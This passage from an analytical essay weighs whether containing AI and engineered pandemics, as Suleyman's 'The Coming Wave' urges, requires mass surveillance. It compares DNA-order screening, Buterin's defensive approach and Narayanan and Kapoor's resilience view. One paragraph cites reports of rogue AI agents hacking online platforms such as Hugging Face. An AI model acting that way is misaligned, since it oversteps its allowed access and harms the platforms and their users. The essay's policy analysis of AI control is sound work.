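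Surveillance would work best against a lone attacker who needs time and visible equipment to prepare. Even then it would have to cover the world, because the attacker could move to a country without it. Bostrom accepts this, and writes that a state that refused, on privacy grounds, to monitor its citizens would be a "delinquent" member of the international community. Preventing catastrophe on his terms would require pressuring free countries as well as dictatorships.

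### Whether people would accept it

Scott Shapiro reviewed *The Coming Wave* for *The Guardian* in September 2023. In the passage that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted, he predicts that normal legal and cultural pushback will probably slow the most disturbing practices Suleyman fears. He cites the Chinese scientist who received worldwide condemnation and a three-year prison sentence after revealing in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and the European Union's plan, then in draft, to prohibit facial recognition in public spaces.

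The gene-editing case shows that a state can punish a scientist, but this offers little reassurance when the state itself conducts the surveillance. The European example is more relevant, although the final law is weaker than the review had suggested. It generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public, with exceptions that include searching for suspects in serious crimes and preventing terrorist attacks. The law therefore permits some surveillance in the kind of emergency that Suleyman and Bhaskar have in mind.

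Shapiro's case also relies on normal pushback, but the argument from prevention concerns times of crisis. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, the United States Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1, and it became law within seven weeks of the attacks. The government later relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of the programme from a leak in 2013, and Congress ended it in 2015. Shapiro could fairly point out that the pushback did come, but it took more than a decade and a whistleblower, and no second attack on the same scale had renewed the fear.

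### What governments did in 2026

The year 2026 offers a mild test of the prediction, because AI models grew much stronger and criminals used them more. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacks since September.

The United States government responded to stronger AI models mainly by putting pressure on their developers. In June an executive order called for a voluntary scheme to give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (*Lawfare*, October 2026) treated the result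 as de facto licensing. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (*Transformer*, December 2026), three major proposals from members of Congress would go further and let the government block dangerous models, though none had become law by early December.

None of these measures involves watching the whole population. The British home secretary's plan to extend live facial recognition nationwide does, but it is a policing programme, and street cameras cannot detect someone attacking a computer network from home. On this evidence, governments worried about powerful AI focus first on the few companies that make it.

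However, one year can show very little. The British agency described the attacks as faster and cheaper versions of familiar ones, so there was no catastrophe to test how a government behaves afterwards. Surveillance could also have grown in secret, as the American phone programme did.

Pressure on developers may also not be enough. The attackers in the British agency's account used cheap open models, which people can run on their own computers, or bought illicit access to other models. Rules for the leading companies do little about open models, so a government that wanted to stop their misuse would have to watch the people using them more closely. Even rules for companies can lead to surveillance, since a developer that must prevent misuse has a reason to read what its customers type.

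## Whether there is a way between catastrophe and surveillance

Suleyman and Bhaskar accept that there is room between catastrophe and total surveillance, since the narrow path runs through it, but they doubt that a society can stay on that path for long. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what kind of monitoring containment needs. By their own definition it needs some, but a government can inspect laboratories without building a panopticon that films everyone at home.

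### The ten steps

The last chapter of *The Coming Wave* offers ten steps towards containment. The first two are technical work on safety, which Suleyman wants on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, and audits to check that the safety measures work. Governments would use bottlenecks in the supply of chips and other essentials to slow development. Critics of technology would help to build it, and companies would pursue safety alongside profit. Suleyman and Bhaskar also want states to build technology themselves and license the most advanced AI systems, and they want treaties to apply the rules internationally. The remaining steps are to create a culture in which developers admit their failures, build popular movements that demand containment, and make all these efforts support one another.

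Audits, bottlenecks, stronger states and treaties all involve watching someone. Auditors mostly watch companies. They examine an AI model, attack it to find its weaknesses and check its developer's claims about it. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), published shortly before the book, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Suleyman argued that regulators should be able to "directly access core technologies" as well as track them from a distance. Such access would intrude on the developer but hardly at all on the public, unless the auditors also read what customers type.

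Control through bottlenecks also starts with companies. Only a few make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could track the chips and the data centres much as they count missiles under an arms treaty. Control gets harder once a developer has trained a model, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Bremmer and Suleyman concede that governments can do little to stop a trained model from spreading, and they expected such models to run on smartphones soon. To keep control then, a government would have to inspect people's phones.

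The same essay calls for "impermeable" governance, with oversight at every stage from the chip factory to the user, because a single gap could let a dangerous system out. It accepts that "some level of online censorship will be necessary" to take down very dangerous open models. If no leak is tolerable, the case for prevention extends from factories to people, and every user needs watching as much as the chip factory does. A government that expects some leaks and prepares for them can end its oversight much earlier in that chain.

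It would help to know which rules a government could enforce without mass surveillance. McCluskey, in *Book review*, objects that *The Coming Wave* explains at length why technologies are hard to contain but hardly considers which rules would be easiest to enforce. For example, he does not see how the proposal to limit copying of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, could work without dramatic restrictions on where anyone may use them. Suleyman could reply that nobody in 2023 knew which rules would hold, and that by looking for bottlenecks he already favours the more enforceable ones. That is fair, but readers still cannot tell from the book how much surveillance containment would require.

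### Who would do the watching

Of Suleyman's ten steps, strengthening the state carries the greatest risk of surveillance. He wants governments to hire technical experts, build their own systems and record the harms that technology causes, but engineers who can build systems for a health ministry can also build them for the secret police.

Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), who reviewed the book for the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, ask why Suleyman relies on the nation-state for ends "so clearly counter to state power." They expect that almost anyone will eventually be able to use the new technologies, so no single state could contain them. Containment would have to be international, and states would have to give up some sovereignty to a world government or something milder.

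Suleyman can answer that he does propose treaties, and that only states have the courts and police to enforce them. He could add that an international authority is not obviously safer, because people can sometimes escape a surveillance state but would have nowhere to go under a global system.

The treaties may be unachievable. Mitcham and Fuchs call many of the ten proposals naive and ask whether any nation or multilateral body could detect and prevent dangerous AI developments around the world. They wonder whether Suleyman is showing the pessimism aversion he warns against. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* identifies American export controls as a more specific obstacle, because they are meant to keep advanced chips from China, and a treaty to limit AI would need China's help.

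The best reply to both is that some controls can spread without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that if the United States made DNA suppliers screen their orders as a condition of selling there, foreign companies might adopt the practice to keep their American customers. This would work only where one country's market is big enough to influence foreign companies, and it would not restrain a government's own laboratories.

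### Telling monitoring from a panopticon

Suleyman and Bhaskar describe the panopticon vividly, but they give no clear test for when acceptable monitoring becomes one. A reasonable test would be based on what the monitoring covers, how much data it collects, who oversees it and whether a later government could undo it.

Coverage probably matters most. A system can leave most people alone if it monitors chip factories or DNA suppliers instead of tracking everyone. Collection matters because asking a buyer one question about a purchase is very different from recording someone's whole day, which creates a record the police could search years later for some other purpose. Oversight means that a court, a legislature or an independent inspector can see what the operators do and order them to stop.

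A government can promise that its surveillance will be reversible, but that is hard to guarantee. A law can expire and an agency can delete its files, but a government that already tracks everyone can intimidate the judges who oversee it and the voters who might repeal its powers. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on how AI could concentrate power, makes a similar point about political systems. It argues that developers must distribute AI's power from the start, because people may be unable to "get to a decentralized future via centralized means."

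Bostrom's freedom tag does fairly well on oversight, since both software and supervisors would watch the officers. It still fails the test, because it covers every person and records nearly everything they do. Live facial recognition is harder to judge. A police force that deleted every unmatched face at once, and needed a judge's approval for its list of suspects, would be running a very different system from Xinjiang's. But the cameras would be the same, and a later government could quickly change the settings.

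### Screening DNA orders

An engineered pandemic, the threat that troubles Suleyman most, is a good case for trying out the test. According to *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the American think tank the Institute for Progress (IFP), almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on synthetic DNA or its chemical relative RNA, and a small number of suppliers dominate complex gene synthesis. A supplier screens an order by comparing it with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer is legitimate before shipping anything.

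Some suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009. In June 2026, Suleyman and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling on American legislators to make it compulsory, which the Foundation for American Innovation published as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The White House issued a narrower policy on 5 November. Under it, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who have to screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* adds that the policy comes fully into force in October 2027. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group.)

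The alternative would be to watch everyone able to place a dangerous order. That group may be growing. The FAI letter reports that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields, though it calls the evidence about the present danger mixed. If AI keeps reducing the expertise required, a government taking this approach would have to watch more people every year and monitor what they read and what they ask their AI assistants.

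The number of suppliers does not grow the way the number of dangerous people does. If a million more people learned how to misuse synthetic DNA but still had to buy it from the same companies, the government would need no more surveillance than before. One step in Suleyman's argument therefore fails, because more dangerous people require more monitoring only if the government has nothing better to monitor than people.

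False alarms also become manageable. Suppose suppliers received ten million orders a year and the software wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of them. Checking those 10,000 orders at an hour each would take about six people working full-time, compared with about 550 to check a single round of alarms in a population of one billion.

Screening does reasonably well on the other parts of the test too. Someone who never orders DNA leaves no trace in the system. The developers of SecureDNA, a screening tool, designed it so that automated checks would not disclose what customers have ordered. The supplier has to know, since it makes the DNA, but the company doing the checking does not. A federal standards agency, NIST, will test the screeners, and the policy calls for a review at least every four years. The weak point is what happens to reports after they reach the FBI, including how long the bureau will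 keep the name of a researcher who had an innocent explanation.

The policy is also easy to undo, because a future administration can revise it without Congress. NTI treats this as a defect, and it is one for security, but a defender of civil liberties might welcome it.

#### When the bottleneck weakens

Screening is far from complete. The policy does not cover private laboratories that take no federal money, and bills to cover them were still before Congress in November. IFP estimates that about 80 percent of commercial suppliers would have to screen before the risk fell meaningfully. If 80 percent did, and each caught a dangerous order nine times in ten, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail about 72 percent of the time. The attacker might then try another supplier, so reporting the order to the authorities matters as much as refusing it.

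A more serious problem is that recent technical advances have made the usual form of screening insufficient on its own, according to Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They add that AI agents may defeat many current methods unless developers improve them. The three work at Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening, so they have no motive to exaggerate its weaknesses. They remain optimistic about better screening, and they also plan to look for signs of misuse at contract laboratories and among suppliers of other biological materials, and to develop ways to report those signs to the police.

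Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench bring the monitoring still closer to the individual. The new federal policy requires such a machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Each of these extensions is sensible, and the result would still be nothing like a panopticon. But they all shift monitoring from a few suppliers towards many customers, as Suleyman predicts. If people could make dangerous DNA at home from ordinary materials, his argument would regain much of its force. Something similar has already happened with open AI models.

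### Defence instead of control

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make attacks fail than find the attackers. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argues that societies should speed up technologies that favour defence, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, stronger encryption and more secure software. An air filter, for example, protects everyone in a room without identifying them. Buterin calls his approach d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He also thinks that places that are easier to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, can have freer government because their people depend less on a powerful protector.

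Buterin accepted that some control might be needed. In a January 2025 update, he suggested first making the users and developers of AI liable for the harm it causes. If that proved too weak, governments could prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only with fresh signatures each week from three international bodies, and the signatures would authorise all the chips or none. The scheme does well on the test for acceptable monitoring because it acts on machines, needs little information about their users and requires several bodies to agree. The bodies could not use it to switch off one dissident's computer, but they would hold enormous power over the world economy.

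Buterin's main difficulty is that some attacks may defeat any defence. Suppose that each person infected with a new virus would pass it to three others, and that filters and other precautions cut transmission by 70 percent. Each case would then lead to 0.9 new cases, and the outbreak would shrink. But if each person would otherwise infect ten others, which is fewer than with measles, each case would still lead to three more, and the outbreak would grow. Defenders also have to fit filters in millions of buildings, while an attacker can choose where to begin. Buterin can answer that filters would at least give people time to develop vaccines, and that a government can install them years before it knows what the threat will be. But Bostrom's black ball is by definition a technology that ordinary defences do not stop.

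Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do not expect sudden upheaval. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society because organisations adapt slowly. They oppose non-proliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. They argue that it is hard to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and that it concentrates power in a few companies whose failure could then harm everyone. They prefer resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. A model often lacks the information to distinguish a salesman's request for an email from a fraudster's, so they would put most of the protection outside the model, in spam filters and secure computer systems.

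This directly challenges the book's claim that containment must be possible. The argument from prevention assumes that nothing milder than mass surveillance would work, and that assumption fails if society can live with the spread of AI. The AI-assisted hacks of 2026 give Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because British officials found them to be faster and cheaper versions of familiar attacks.

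Resilience works, though, only if society survives the first disaster well enough to learn from it, and an engineered pandemic might not allow that. Slow adaptation can also help attackers. A hospital may take years to replace its old software, while a criminal can use a new AI model on the day of its release. AI agents may also do harm without a criminal directing them. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) mentions swarms of rogue agents that hacked online platforms, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that restricting AI to a few organizations would not have helped there, since the agents belonged to OpenAI.

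Worley, an American air force captain who reviewed *The Coming Wave* for Air University, also thinks the book neglects gradual adaptation, which could lead to different outcomes, though he finds its vision of deep surveillance states plausible. Suleyman could reply that the technologies improve too quickly for institutions to keep up, and that adaptation does not always favour freedom. Chinese cities built much of their surveillance in small steps, some of them meant to improve traffic.

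These positions are closer in practice than in theory. Kapoor signed the same letter on DNA screening as Suleyman, which was consistent with his position because screening restricts a dangerous material and not AI models. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), also combines screening with early detection, tracing attacks to their source, emergency response and recovery. Because none of these measures has to catch everything by itself, a government has less reason to demand the perfect coverage that only mass surveillance seems to offer.

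### How Suleyman's view has moved

In the interview *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (Wiblin and Harris 2023), Suleyman described the spread of powerful tools to small groups as the chief near-term threat, with AI that escapes human control perhaps a decade away. In an essay that year, he and Bremmer also warned that AI would help those who wield it "surveil, deceive, and even control populations." They nevertheless thought that outside China, AI was more likely to weaken states than to strengthen them, because a handful of companies controlled it. They wanted those companies to help write the rules, with governments keeping the final veto.

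By November 2025, Suleyman's main concern was containing AI itself. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) explains containment as "secure and control" and applies it to AI systems that may become much more capable than people. He proposes building systems for particular fields, such as medicine, with real limits on their autonomy. The next month he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not keep developing a system that might "run away from us" (*Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025).

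He went further in 2026. In September, when Microsoft published a code of conduct for its models, he told Herrera that AI companies should disclose how capable their models are to "responsible third parties." He listed obstacles to placing outside evaluators inside companies, including the difficulty of finding neutral ones. In a 30 November interview reported in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026), he said that developers should not build a system they cannot align with human well-being and should "stop entirely." That is a change of emphasis from the book, in which he doubted that any company would give up something so valuable on its own.

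This newer kind of containment needs less surveillance of the public, since most of the monitoring would happen inside AI companies, but it also offers less protection against a surveillance state. A ruler who wanted to watch everyone could use an AI that stayed within its limits and obeyed orders. Suleyman says his systems should serve humanity, but someone has to give them instructions, and the 2025 statement barely addresses what happens when those instructions come from a government seeking control.

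The older problem also remains. Suleyman writes that every laboratory, start-up and government must work constantly on containment, and that this is before anyone deals with "the bad actors and the crazy garage tinkerers," whose existence seemed in 2023 to require watching everyone.
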